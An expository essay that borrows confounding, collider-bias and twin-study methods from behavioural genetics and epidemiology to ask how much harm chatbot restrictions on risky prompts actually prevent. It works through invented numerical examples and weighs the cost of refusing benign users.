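# Confounding by Intent in AI Misuse Data: When Restricting Risky Prompts Reduces Harm

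## How a shared disposition can mislead

Data on the misuse of AI systems can be confounded by intent. People who mean to hurt someone may ask a chatbot about weapons, poisons or past attacks, and some of them go on to commit violence. Their intent came before the questions and may explain both the questions and the violence, so a correlation between the two does not show that the chatbot's answers contributed to the violence. If intent explains the whole correlation, refusing to answer would not prevent any of the violence.

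Officials and companies already treat tighter limits as prevention. On December 3, 2026, a coalition of US state and local prosecutors urged OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies to expand their safeguards against the use of AI to plan gun violence. AP's *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that the appeal followed a mass shooting in Canada and suicides in Florida and Texas, all reportedly linked to AI chats. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks. The limits apply regardless of the user's age or reason for asking, even when other websites have the same details, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026).

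Such limits are one kind of *access restriction*, which is any measure that keeps an answer or a tool from users, such as a single refusal, an account ban or a shutdown. They target *risky prompts*, which are requests whose answers could help someone cause harm, whatever the reason for asking. A user's *disposition* is a lasting or passing inclination that affects both what they ask and what they do. Here it mainly means harmful intent.

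Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, has counted more than 30 publicly known cases in which people used AI to prepare or carry out violence, and links them to over 70 deaths, according to Novinky.cz's *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* (2026). This count can't show how strongly risky prompts are linked to harm, because it leaves out attackers who never used a chatbot and people who typed the same questions and harmed nobody. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 also lacks a baseline, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

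That last group is probably large. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people bring up violence with ChatGPT to make sense of the news, to express fear or anger, or in fictional and historical contexts. So it is only a reasonable presumption that accounts which send risky prompts are tied to harm far more often than other accounts. Even an exact figure for the difference would not show how much harm a block would prevent.

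### Confounding

*Confounding* occurs when two things are associated wholly or partly because a third thing causes both. *Nurture might be nature* (Hart, Little and van Bergen, 2021) gives an example. Researchers using a large dataset found that people who had more books at home as adolescents had better literacy as adults, and concluded that growing up with books at home improves adult skills. But parents who read well may own more books, and they also pass on genes that influence reading. Their children might have read well even without the books.

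The correlation is real either way, but it doesn't show how a child's reading would change if somebody added books to the house or removed them. The change could be large, small or zero. Hart and colleagues note that the books may still have an effect of their own. Researchers tend to settle such questions according to their own leanings. McGue (1997), in *A Behavioral-Genetic Perspective on Children of Alcoholics*, observed that biologically minded researchers attributed the raised risk of alcoholism in alcoholics' children to genes, while psychosocially minded researchers attributed it to the home.

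Mistakes of this kind can lead to unjustified advice. One team found that parents with math anxiety had children with math anxiety, blamed the parents' help with homework, and concluded that such parents should stop helping. Hart and colleagues object that the parents may also have passed on genetic risks for both math anxiety and weak math skills, so the data do not justify the advice. In effect, the team recommended restricting children's access to help because of a confounded correlation.

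Confounding is only one reason why a restriction can fail. Suppose somebody removes the books and the child reads just as well as before. The books may never have mattered, or they may have mattered a lot and the child got the same help from the public library, which is called *substitution*. The reading scores would be the same in both cases, but the policy lesson would differ, because a restriction that also covered the library might have a large effect if the child went there, while no restriction on books would have any effect if they never mattered. The same ambiguity arises when a user commits an attack after a chatbot refuses to help, and it could easily arise with OpenAI's limits on details that other websites also carry.

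### Gene–environment correlation

Behavioural geneticists, who study how genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour, met this problem decades ago. They estimate a trait's *heritability*, the share of the differences in that trait within a given population that is due to genetic differences, usually by comparing identical with fraternal twins. Few of them were surprised that temperament or drinking is partly heritable. They found it odder that measures of people's surroundings, such as the parenting they received or the events in their lives, are nearly as heritable as behaviour, according to Plomin (2014), in *Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Era of DNA*.

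Genes affect how people behave and what they are good at, which in turn affects where they end up and how others treat them. A person's genes can therefore be correlated with having a strict father or going through a divorce, even though no gene codes for either. This is called *gene–environment correlation*. Robert Plomin, John DeFries and John Loehlin distinguished three types in a 1977 paper, and Scarr and McCartney's *How People Make Their Own Environments* (1983) built them into a theory of child development.

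In *passive* correlation, parents supply both the genes and the home, and the child does nothing to bring the two together. The home library is an example.

In *evocative* correlation, a person's behaviour draws a particular response from others. Knafo and Jaffee (2013) note in *Gene–environment correlation in developmental psychopathology* that a child who has trouble controlling his behaviour may receive more harsh discipline than a compliant child. An observer who sees only that harshly disciplined children behave worse might conclude that the discipline caused the behaviour, when the behaviour may have prompted the discipline.

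In *active* correlation, people choose their surroundings. Knafo and Jaffee give the example of an aggressive teenager who breaks rules without qualms and looks for friends who will go along with it. Parents and teachers may blame the friends for behavior that began before the friendship.

These correlations are common. In *Genetic risk of psychopathology predicts environmental risk*, Socrates, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested nine polygenic scores against 49 environmental risk factors in 307,493 UK Biobank participants. Each polygenic score adds up many small DNA differences associated with a trait. Of the 441 associations, 212 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Very weak associations can be statistically significant in a sample that large, so the count is evidence of how widespread such links are but doesn't measure their strength.

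A correlation of this kind does not rule out a real effect of the environment. Most of the studies that Knafo and Jaffee introduced in their journal issue found both the correlation and an environmental effect. When a difficult child provokes harsh discipline, for example, the discipline may teach the child aggression. *Evocative effects of children's education-associated genetics on maternal parenting* studied 83,627 Norwegian sets of mother, father and child. Mothers did slightly more reading-related activity with children whose DNA favoured educational success (coefficient 0.03). Although the children's disposition had prompted this extra activity, it still helped them, accounting for a small part of the genetic effect on their later school performance.

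A geneticist named Roberts argued that gene–environment correlation is just genetics, since it makes no difference whether genes act through the outside world or through the machinery of the cell. In a reply written for the 1977 paper and quoted by Plomin, Loehlin said that "in practice it often matters quite a few whits", above all to someone who wants to intervene. Similarly, the effect of a restriction depends on how intent leads to harm. One would-be attacker may already have everything the attack needs and question the chatbot only as a by-product of planning. Another may succeed only because the chatbot answered. Intent is the first cause in both cases, but withholding the answer changes the outcome only for the second attacker.

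### Exposure and response

*Gene–environment interaction* means that the same exposure affects people differently depending on their genes. It differs from gene–environment correlation, which means that people's genes are related to the environments they encounter.

Phenylketonuria is the textbook case of a disorder that is entirely genetic in origin but can still be treated by restricting an exposure. Children who have it cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a component of ordinary protein, so a normal diet damages their brains. A diet low in phenylalanine prevents most of the damage. The diet doesn't benefit anyone else, because people without the disorder can eat the same food without harm.

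Interactions are harder to find than this example suggests. Dick (2011), in *Gene-environment interaction in psychological traits and disorders*, lists several difficulties, including statistical power, the scales on which researchers measure environments, and telling different types of interaction apart. Power matters most here because if an exposure affects only a small minority, the average effect across everyone exposed can be close to zero even when the effect within that minority is large.

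### From genes to AI users

The pieces carry over to AI use as follows.

| Behavioural genetics | AI use |
|---|---|
| Genotype | Disposition, mainly harmful intent |
| Environment | A risky prompt that the system answers |
| Outcome blamed on the environment | Harmful act |
| Active correlation | Intent leads the user to ask |
| Evocative correlation | The user's manner or framing changes the reply |
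| Passive correlation | No close counterpart |
| Gene–environment interaction | The answer matters only to users with intent |

This division of roles agrees with a common account of misuse. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the user supplies the harmful aim and the AI system changes what the user can accomplish. The size of that change depends on the user's expertise, the task, the model's reliability, and the other tools and information available. Because the aim comes from the user, a refusal can withhold only the ability.

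Active correlation is the more familiar part of the problem. Users choose their own questions, and those who plan harm have more reason than others to ask risky ones. This makes answers look more dangerous than they are.

The evocative path is less obvious, and it can bias the comparison in the opposite direction. A chatbot responds to the whole conversation, including the tone, the stated purpose and anything the user revealed earlier. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT will share misusable information more cautiously when recent chats show warning signs of violence, as Bot Mutiny reports. Researchers can isolate this response by holding the task fixed and varying only the stated intent, as in the 115 prompt sets of *OpenSafeIntent* (2026). Ordinary records lack this control. If the system works as OpenAI intends, the users it refuses will include many dangerous people, and the users it answers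 will be mostly harmless, along with some who hid their purpose well. An analyst who compared the two groups could find more violence after refusals than after answers, and might conclude without justification that refusing is useless or that answering is safe. OpenAI's limits on details of past mass attacks avoid this problem because they apply to everyone, but users still decide whether to ask.

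Passive correlation requires a third party who gives a person both the disposition and the exposure before the person has chosen anything. Biological parents do this for every child they raise, because they provide both the genes and the home. Chatbot users usually have no such third party. A fairly close exception is an extremist group that recruits a teenager, supplies the grievance and then recommends a chatbot for the planning. An analyst of such a case would have to treat the group as a common cause.

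With interaction, the harm that results from an answer depends on the user's intent. Instructions for a weapon add to the abilities of both a novelist and an attacker, but only the attacker uses them to do harm. Interaction can occur alongside active correlation, since users with harmful intent may be more likely both to ask and to act on the answer. The link between prompts and harm is then partly confounded and partly causal, and the causal part is limited to a small group. A refusal inconveniences the novelist without preventing harm, but it may make a large difference to what the attacker does.

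### Where the analogy is weak

The two problems share a structure in which one cause affects both an exposure and an outcome. The comparison doesn't assume that misuse is genetic, and it would hold even if harmful intent came entirely from a bad month.

The bad month does point to a real difference, though, since a genotype lasts for life and intent can be brief. OpenAI itself stresses how quickly intent can pass from words to action, but it can also fade. A refusal that only delays someone could therefore prevent harm, if the intent fades before the person finds the answer elsewhere.

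A conversation can also change the user's intent. Upbringing does not change the DNA sequence a child inherited, so geneticists can be confident about which came first. With a chatbot, intent and conversation may affect each other. A long exchange could strengthen a grievance that was weak at the start, or calm it. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end chats in which a user fixates on violence. If that measure works, it may do so by changing the user's intent, and an analysis that treats intent as fixed beforehand would miss the effect.

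The most serious weakness is that intent is hard to measure. Geneticists can allow for genes they have never identified, because identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share half on average. There is no comparable way to know that two ChatGPT users share an intent. Companies have to infer it, largely from what users type, and according to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has not defined its warning signs and is still working on how to recognise them reliably. To separate the effect of the answer from that of the intent, an analyst would also want to compare dangerous users who asked risky questions with equally dangerous users who did not, but a company that identifies dangerous users by their questions has no record of the ones who never asked.

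## A causal model of what a restriction prevents

No company can see every user's intent, but imagining one that could helps show which quantities determine how much harm a restriction prevents and how wrong the raw figures can be.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a drawing in which every arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) recommends such graphs because drawing one forces researchers to state which variables they believe affect others and which they believe do not.

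The graph for AI misuse needs three variables: the user's disposition (D), asking a risky question (Q) and harm (Y). Arrows run from D to both Q and Y, because intent makes people more likely to ask and to do harm. There may also be an arrow from Q to Y, because the answer may contribute to harm. The dispute over restrictions is about this arrow, since blocking removes only this one.

The data, however, reflect every connection between Q and Y, including the one through D, which epidemiologists call a back-door path. An analyst can close this path by comparing only users with the same disposition. If nothing else affects both asking and harm, any remaining association is the effect of the answers.

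*Identifiability, exchangeability and confounding revisited* (Greenland and Robins, 2009) explains confounding without a graph. In its terms, confounding is any difference between the harm askers would have done if nobody had answered them and the harm non-askers did, because the answers cannot have caused that difference.

Researchers can control for too much. Greenland and Robins recall that studies of diet and heart disease often adjusted for blood pressure and cholesterol measured after the diet had begun, which removed part of the diet's effect. Researchers studying chat logs would make the same mistake if they compared only users with equally detailed attack plans and the AI's answers had supplied that detail.

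Causal graphs also can't contain loops, but intent and conversation can influence each other. The usual solution is to give each variable a time, so that Monday's intent affects Monday's questions, and the answers affect Tuesday's intent. Here, D means intent before the first risky question. If an answer then strengthens a grievance, the harm that follows counts as an effect of the answer.

### The formula

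For a block that stops every answer to a risky prompt on one service:

Harm prevented = Σ N × q × r × (1 − s)

The sum runs over types of user, such as those with and without harmful intent. The terms for each type are:

- N, the number of users of that type.
- q, the share of them who ask a risky question.
- r, the rise in the probability of harm that an answer causes, compared with having no such help from anywhere.
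- s, the share of that rise which users recover by substitution.

The terms multiply, so a block prevents nothing if any of N, q or r is zero, or if s is one. Randomised trials can help estimate r, and shutdowns and feature bans can help estimate s. A company's own records are mostly useful for estimating N and q, and even for those the company has to guess who has intent. The value of s can exceed one if blocked users move to a less careful system that helps them more than the original would have.

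Researchers should check whether a risk estimate already accounts for substitutes before multiplying it by (1 − s). In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) sketch how a company might argue that its assistant adds little risk. They estimate the risk with the assistant and its safeguards deployed, then subtract the risk without the assistant. Each risk is the expected number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the average chance of success given how long people will keep trying. The risk without the assistant should already include whatever people can do with textbooks, search engines and rival chatbots, so multiplying the difference by (1 − s) would count those substitutes twice.

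*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a different baseline, in which attackers make little or no use of AI. Its estimates can show how much AI as a whole adds to the risk of cyberattacks, but they would overstate what a block by one company prevents, because attackers could turn to another company's model. The paper also separates the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. The simple formula combines the first three into r and treats all harms as equally bad.

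The same issue arises when a developer considers releasing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing such a model with existing tools and proprietary models, because the model adds little risk if its capabilities are already easy to get elsewhere. Most evaluations still do not make that comparison systematically.

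### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A chatbot has 100,000 users, of whom 1,000 have harmful intent. Of those 1,000, 60% ask risky questions, as do 2% of the other users. Over the next year, 5% of the users with harmful intent do harm, as do 0.01% of the rest. The chatbot's answers have no effect on whether a user does harm.

There are then 2,580 askers, of whom 600 have intent, and they cause about 30 harms, a rate of 1.17%. The 97,420 non-askers also cause about 30 harms, a rate of 0.03%. Askers therefore cause harm about 38 times as often as non-askers, but a perfect block would prevent none of it. An analyst who attributed all of the askers' excess harm to the answers would expect the block to prevent about 29 harms.

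The gap in harm rates arises because 23% of askers have harmful intent, compared with 0.4% of non-askers. Askers and non-askers with the same intent do harm at the same rate, which is 5% for users with harmful intent and 0.01% for users without it.

Now suppose the answers raise the rate of harm among askers with intent from 5% to 8%, and nothing else changes. A perfect block prevents 600 × 3%, or 18 harms. If 70% of the blocked askers with intent find an equally good substitute, the block prevents 5.4. The analyst who attributes all the excess harm to the answers now gets about 47 harms, which combines the 18 the answers caused with the same 29 from confounding as before.

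Confounding therefore inflates the association by 29 harms, whether or not the answers contribute to harm. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 47, but it doesn't show that the true figure is zero. Intent explains most of the link between risky prompts and violence, but restrictions would still prevent the other 18 harms.

| Invented scenario | Harms by askers | Excess harm blamed on answers | Prevented by one company's block | Prevented if the block also covers substitutes |
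|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers have no effect | 30 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers matter, no substitutes | 48 | 47 | 18 | 18 |
| Answers matter, 70% find a substitute | 48 | 47 | 5.4 | 18 |
| Answers matter, everyone finds a substitute | 48 | 47 | 0 | 18 |

### Users who would do harm anyway, only with help, or never

The 3-point rise is an average over people whom the answer affects differently. In the simplest reading, 30 of the 600 askers with intent do harm whether or not they get the answer, 18 do harm only if they get it, and 552 never do harm. A block therefore changes the outcome only for the 18. *Sufficient component cause simulations* lists the epidemiological terms for these three groups, in the same order, as "doomed", "causal" and "immune".

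There is also a "preventive" type, people who do harm only if they are *not* exposed, such as a user whom the conversation would have calmed down. Rates alone don't show how many such people there are, because a net rise of 18 harms could also mean that answers enabled 25 and averted 7. In that case, the block would still prevent a net 18 harms, but it would also cause 7. A system that could tell the two groups apart would do better than a block.

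Nobody can tell which users are the 18, because we can observe each person only with the answer or only without it. Even if police find that an attacker followed a chatbot's instructions exactly, they may not know whether the attacker needed them. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes cases of disease that an exposure helped cause from excess cases, which would not have occurred without it. An attack by someone who used a chatbot but already had an equivalent manual belongs only to the first group, because the chatbot's answer contributed to the attack but a refusal would not have prevented it.

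One company's block prevents no harm in the top row of the table, where answers have no effect, or in the bottom row, where everyone finds a substitute. As with the books at home and the public library, a wider block helps only in the bottom row, where it prevents 18 harms. To tell which case applies, an evaluator must learn what blocked users did next. A user who did harm without help from anywhere did not need the answer, while one who got the help elsewhere may have needed it.

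### Why banned accounts mislead

Companies know most about the accounts they ban, but a ban may depend on both what the user asked and what the user did. That would make it a *collider*, a variable that two others affect, and studying only banned accounts could then distort the association between what users ask and what they do.

*Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example from the start of the pandemic. If a country tests only health workers and people sick enough to need a hospital, the health workers who test positive include many mild cases, while everybody else who tests positive is severely ill. In the test data, working in health care then seems to protect people from severe disease.

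Much the same can happen with bans. If the company bans every invented user who sends a risky prompt or turns out to have done harm, then 1.2% of the banned askers did harm, compared with 100% of the banned non-askers, because a non-asker could only get banned by doing harm. Asking risky questions then appears to strongly reduce violence, even though the answers have no effect in this example. If the company instead banned only users who had both sent risky prompts and done harm, the banned accounts would include no non-askers and no harmless users to compare.

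Associations in real data can reverse in this way too. Griffith and colleagues describe a British symptom-tracking app on which people who took ACE inhibitors, a type of blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely to report COVID-19. Among only the users who had taken a test, the drug seemed mildly protective, most likely because the two groups had entered the data in different ways.

This selection bias adds to confounding by intent, and even perfect knowledge of intent would not remove it. In the example, all banned non-askers do harm, whether or not they have intent. Drawing the sample from all accounts before anyone decides whom to ban removes this bias.

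### How strong would the confounding have to be?

If analysts cannot measure intent, they can still ask how strong it would have to be to explain what they see. This is called sensitivity analysis. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed a simple version, the *E-value*. It is the minimum strength of association, expressed as a risk ratio, that an unmeasured confounder would need to have with both the exposure and the outcome in order to explain an observed association completely. For an observed risk ratio RR above 1:

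E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

In one Brazilian study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The E-value is 7.2, which means that a confounder such as the mother's smoking could explain away the result if it had a 7.2-fold association with both formula feeding and death, but not if both associations were weaker. VanderWeele and Ding note that even two- or threefold associations are not particularly common in biomedical and social research, so they regard the evidence for an effect as reasonably strong.

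The invented ratio of 38 has an E-value of about 76, which in medicine would look unassailable. But the effect in that example is zero. To see why, an analyst needs the bias factor, the most by which a confounder of given strength can multiply a risk ratio:

B = (a × b) / (a + b − 1)

Here *a* is the confounder's association with the outcome and *b* is its association with the exposure. Users with intent are 500 times as likely to do harm as other users, and intent is about 57 times as common among askers as among non-askers. This gives a bias factor of about 51, which is more than enough to explain a ratio of 38.

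Intent is an unusually strong confounder because it is almost by definition a cause of harm, so the usual intuitions about E-values don't carry over to misuse data. *Contextualizing E-values for Interpretable Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding Analyses* (2020) proposes comparing the hypothetical confounder with the variables a study measured. That is sensible in general, but the comparison could be falsely reassuring if a company has measured only variables such as age, country and subscription type, because none of them is likely to confound nearly as strongly as intent.

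Sensitivity analysis can also support a real effect. When answers raise the rate of harm to 8%, askers do harm about 61 times as often as non-askers, but the bias factor rises only to about 53. Dividing the first number by the second leaves a ratio of at least 1.16 that intent cannot explain. The answers multiplied the askers' harm by 1.6, so the method correctly finds an effect but understates it. The bias factor cannot exceed the smaller of *a* and *b*. An analyst who was sure that intent is at most 57 times as common among askers as among non-askers could therefore conclude that intent does not fully explain the difference in harm, without knowing how strongly intent predicts harm.

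In practice the analyst would have to justify the figure of 57, and no company has published such a number. The E-value also doesn't account for selection bias or measurement error, so it cannot fix those problems in a study of banned accounts. VanderWeele and Ding warn that a small E-value means only that the evidence for an effect is weak, not that there is evidence of no effect.

Another approach is to estimate each user's intent, perhaps with a classifier that reads their chats, and adjust for the estimate. If the estimate is noisy, this can leave most of the bias in place. *How to interpret associations between polygenic scores, environmental risks, and phenotypes* (Pingault, Allegrini and colleagues, 2022) gives a numerical example in which an environmental exposure has no effect on a trait, but the same genes influence both. Adjusting for a polygenic score that captures only a tenth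 of the relevant genetic differences lowers the association between exposure and trait only from 0.21 to 0.19. A crude measure of intent would probably also leave most of the confounding, and the analyst might mistake the remainder for the effect of the answers.

### Comparing users with themselves

A person's lasting traits can't explain why they did harm this week and not last month. Drug-safety researchers use this fact by comparing different periods in the same person's life. *Self-Controlled Designs in Pharmacoepidemiology* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of whether the antibiotic clarithromycin triggers heart attacks. The researchers checked whether patients who had a heart attack had been on the drug in the 14 days before it, and compared this with 100 other 14-day windows for the same patients. Genes and other stable characteristics cancel out in this comparison,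 even unmeasured ones.

An analyst could do the same with the available chat records of people who committed violence, by checking whether they received answers to risky questions more often in the two weeks before the attack than in earlier two-week periods. This would control for a lifelong violent temperament, but not for a plan formed a month before the attack. Someone who decides on an attack will start asking questions about it *because* of the decision, so the questions would cluster before the attack even if the answers were worthless.

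Bots and colleagues describe a variant that uses people without the outcome to estimate how exposure changes over time, and subtracts that trend. It assumes that the trend is the same in people with and without the outcome. This may be tolerable for antibiotics, but it is hard to believe for attackers, whose questions are likely to change because they are planning an attack. The method also works best when the exposure has a short-lived effect and the outcome has an exact date. An attack usually has a date, but what a user learned from an answer may last for years.

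Within-user comparison is therefore most useful for separating lasting disposition from passing intent. If users asked risky questions no more often before an attack than at other times, that would be evidence against recent answers having triggered it. A cluster of risky questions before the attack would be much harder to interpret.

### When a restriction prevents more harm

Most obviously, the answers have to matter, meaning that r is large for some group of users. The size of r depends on what else an attacker lacks. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, point out that a toxin's design is only dangerous if somebody can also make and distribute the toxin. So r is close to zero for a user who can't obtain the ingredients, however good the instructions are, but it could be large for one who has the ingredients and doesn't know what to do with them.

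Restrictions also prevent more when substitutes are poor or hard to obtain. The quality of a substitute can vary from user to user. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, but highly motivated malicious actors remain a concern. Therefore, s is likely to be highest among the most determined people, who may also be planning the worst attacks. Using a single average of s for all users would overstate the restriction's benefit.

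Substitutes also improve with time. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) estimated that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and catching up. A block on a new capability may work at first and then stop working as other models acquire that capability. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before this happens an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare defences against what bad actors will soon be able to do. On this view, a restriction can be worth having even if s eventually reaches one, provided somebody uses the time to prepare those defences.

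Weak or brief intent also makes a restriction more effective. Clymer and colleagues model persistence as a distribution, in which some people will work on an attack for weeks and others for months. Safeguards make an attack take longer, so the least persistent give up. For brief intent, suppose that the 70% who would find a substitute need a week to do so, and half of them lose interest in that week. The share recovered by substitution falls to 35%, and the hypothetical block prevents 11.7 harms instead of 5.4.

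Finally, the block itself may deter people. A refusal, a warning or the fear of being reported to the police could persuade someone to abandon a plan that never required the chatbot's help. The formula does not include this effect, and neither does the model of Clymer and colleagues, which assumes a fixed number of attempts per year. Deterrence can prevent harm even when r is zero. If a refusal led one in ten of the 30 users who would do harm anyway to give up, the block would prevent 3 harms in the scenario where answers have no effect. That benefit would come from confronting the user rather than withholding information, so a warning might achieve it without a refusal.

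### What a restriction costs

In the worked example, a perfect block on risky prompts refuses 1,980 users who mean no harm, or 110 for each harm prevented. If 70% of users with intent find a substitute, that ratio rises to 367. For each benign user, the refusal could be a minor annoyance or a serious loss, depending on the question. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, give the example of a language model that is barred from producing any text related to violence, and so cannot help anyone analyse or write fiction that refers to it.

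Blocking risky prompts can also deprive the company of warning signs. Bashir and colleagues illustrate the difference between prediction and causation with yellow fingertips, which may predict gum disease because smoking can cause both. Cleaning the fingers would not prevent gum disease, but a dentist might still want to look at them. Similarly, risky prompts may help the company identify people who need attention, even if answering the prompts makes no difference to harm.

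This information is lost when users move to an open-weight model on their own computers, because the developer cannot oversee how they use it. The loss could outweigh the benefit of the block. Suppose, in the invented example, that 420 of the 600 askers with intent leave for an equally helpful model that nobody monitors. The block prevents 5.4 harms. But if monitoring would have stopped more than about one in seven of the harms planned by the users it covers, the company would have prevented more harms by answering and monitoring than by refusing.

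This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that people who leave reveal nothing first. A refused prompt can still be recorded. In the safeguards that Clymer and colleagues describe, a classifier blocks and logs each harmful request, and a human reviews the most serious cases for a possible report to the authorities. The company still loses everything the user would have typed afterwards.

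### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to weigh such costs against the harm prevented. They call it the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*, and it is the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses / number of uses) × (harm of an average misuse / benefit of an average use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on misuses / average effect on uses)

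The paper's prose inverts the equation for the Targetedness Ratio, putting the loss of legitimate use in the numerator. The equation must be the intended version, because the paper argues that a higher ratio favours intervention. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm an intervention removes divided by the benefit it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the intervention.

In the worked example, 48 askers with intent do harm after receiving an answer, and 1,980 benign users also receive answers. A perfect block refuses everyone. If the analyst assumes that each refused misuse is a harm prevented, the block breaks even when one harm is about 41 times as bad as one benign answer is good. But 30 of the 48 would have done harm anyway, so the block prevents only 18 harms and the break-even ratio is 110. With 70% substitution among users with intent, it is 367. The framework gives the right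 result in every case as long as "average effect on misuses" means the change in harm and not the number of refusals. But it has no separate term for harm that would happen anyway or for substitutes, so an analyst can easily enter the wrong number.

Anderljung and Hazell list three circumstances that favour restricting capabilities: other interventions are insufficient, the potential harm is large, and the restriction can be well targeted. *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), an updated version of the paper, keeps all three. None of them directly addresses whether the answer changes what the user does, or whether the user can get it elsewhere. Anderljung and Hazell do consider substitutes when discussing toxin-design software. They argue that restricting access is worthwhile even if some rogue actors train their own models, because fewer people would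 be able to cause harm. This assumes that s in the formula is below one.

Their emphasis on targeting adds something new. Suppose the company refuses only users whose behaviour over many chats looks suspicious, and that this catches 80% of the askers with intent and 10% of the others. Without substitution, the block prevents 14.4 harms instead of 18, but refuses only 198 benign users instead of 1,980. The break-even point falls from 110 to about 14. Targeting a block well can therefore matter more than making it complete.

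Benign users can substitute as well, which was left out of the calculation that gave 367. If 70% of them also find the answer elsewhere with little trouble, the block deprives only 594 of them, and the break-even point returns to 110. Substitution then reduces the harm prevented and the benefit withheld from benign users by the same proportion. It worsens the tradeoff only if people with harmful intent search harder or more skillfully than benign users.

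## Twin, sibling and adoption studies

Nobody can measure intent well enough to compare only users who share it. Behavioural geneticists can't measure temperament perfectly either, but they can remove much of its influence without measuring it, by studying relatives who share it to a known degree.

### Identical twins who differ in exposure

In a *co-twin control* study, researchers look for pairs in which one twin had more of an exposure than the other, and check whether that twin also had more of the outcome. Identical (monozygotic, or MZ) twins have the same genes and usually grew up in the same home, so neither their genes nor their shared home can explain a difference between them.

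The researchers then estimate the association among everyone in the sample, within fraternal pairs and within identical pairs. If the exposure causes the outcome and nothing confounds the link, all three estimates should be about equal. If upbringing confounds it, the association should be weaker within both types of pair than in the whole sample. If genes confound it, the association should shrink within fraternal pairs and further within identical pairs. An association that comes entirely from shared genes and upbringing should disappear within identical pairs.

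Interviewers in Virginia asked female twins about stressful events in the past year, such as divorce, assault or job loss, and when any episode of major depression had begun. Across the whole sample, the odds that an episode would begin were 5.64 times as high in a month with such an event as in other months. The ratio was 4.52 within fraternal pairs and 3.58 within identical pairs. This pattern is consistent with genes explaining part of the link and the events causing much of the rest.

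How much of the association remained depends on the scale. Dividing 3.58 by 5.64 gives 63%, but an odds ratio of 1 means no association, so it is better to subtract 1 from each figure first, which gives 56%. On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, the share is 74%. The 56% figure is the most relevant to prevention because, for a rare outcome, the excess odds are roughly proportional to the number of extra cases.

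The interviewers also judged whether each woman's own behaviour could have contributed to the event. Events that were probably just bad luck still raised the odds of depression by a factor of 2.85, although selection could have had little influence on them. At the same level of severity, events that the woman may have helped bring about were about 1.8 times as strongly associated with depression.

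A newer study found less confounding. *Stressful life events increase the risk of major depressive episodes* (Bjørndal, Kendler and colleagues, 2023) followed 2,299 Norwegian twins and found that the overall association between stressful events and depression was about as strong within identical pairs as in the full sample. The study counted only events that came before the depression, so the depression could not have caused them. For long unemployment and lasting money problems, the association was even stronger within pairs, whereas confounding by shared genes or upbringing would normally make it weaker.

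A difference between identical twins doesn't show whether a life event or depression came first, so the timing of each matters. Ball, Siribaddana and colleagues (2010), in *Environmental exposures and their genetic or environmental contribution to depression and fatigue*, asked 4,024 twins in Sri Lanka about events in the past year, but about depression at any time in their lives. A depression from years earlier could therefore have led to last year's divorce. The researchers deliberately chose events that people's behaviour can bring about, and estimated that genetic differences accounted for 44% of the variation in them.

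### Cannabis

Cannabis is a closer analogy to risky prompts than stressful events are. People choose to use it, and governments restrict it partly because its users have more problems than other people. *Limited Psychological and Social Effects of Lifetime Cannabis Use Frequency* (Zellers, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) followed 4,078 twins in Minnesota and Colorado from adolescence into adulthood. Across individuals, more frequent use was associated with 20 of 22 outcomes, almost all of them bad. When twins were compared with their own co-twins, only three associations remained statistically significant: symptoms of cannabis use disorder, tobacco use and use of other illegal drugs.

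The cannabis figures below are the rise in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation rise in cannabis use. The share remaining for depression is calculated from the excess odds.

| Exposure and outcome | Whole sample | Within identical pairs | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressful events and depression in Virginia (odds ratio) | 5.64 | 3.58 | 56% |
| Cannabis use and cannabis use disorder | 0.37 | 0.16 | 43% |
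| Cannabis use and tobacco use | 0.25 | 0.06 | 24% |
| Cannabis use and other illegal drugs | 0.25 | 0.04 | 16% |
| Cannabis use and legal problems | 0.09 | 0.01 | 11% |

Cannabis use disorder tops the cannabis rows, as expected, since nobody can develop it without using cannabis. The tobacco result largely disappeared when Zellers and colleagues accounted for the twins' earlier smoking. People who used more cannabis had more trouble with the law, but their twins had nearly as much. The sample used little cannabis, with at least half reporting none at any of the earlier assessments, so the results may not hold for heavy users.

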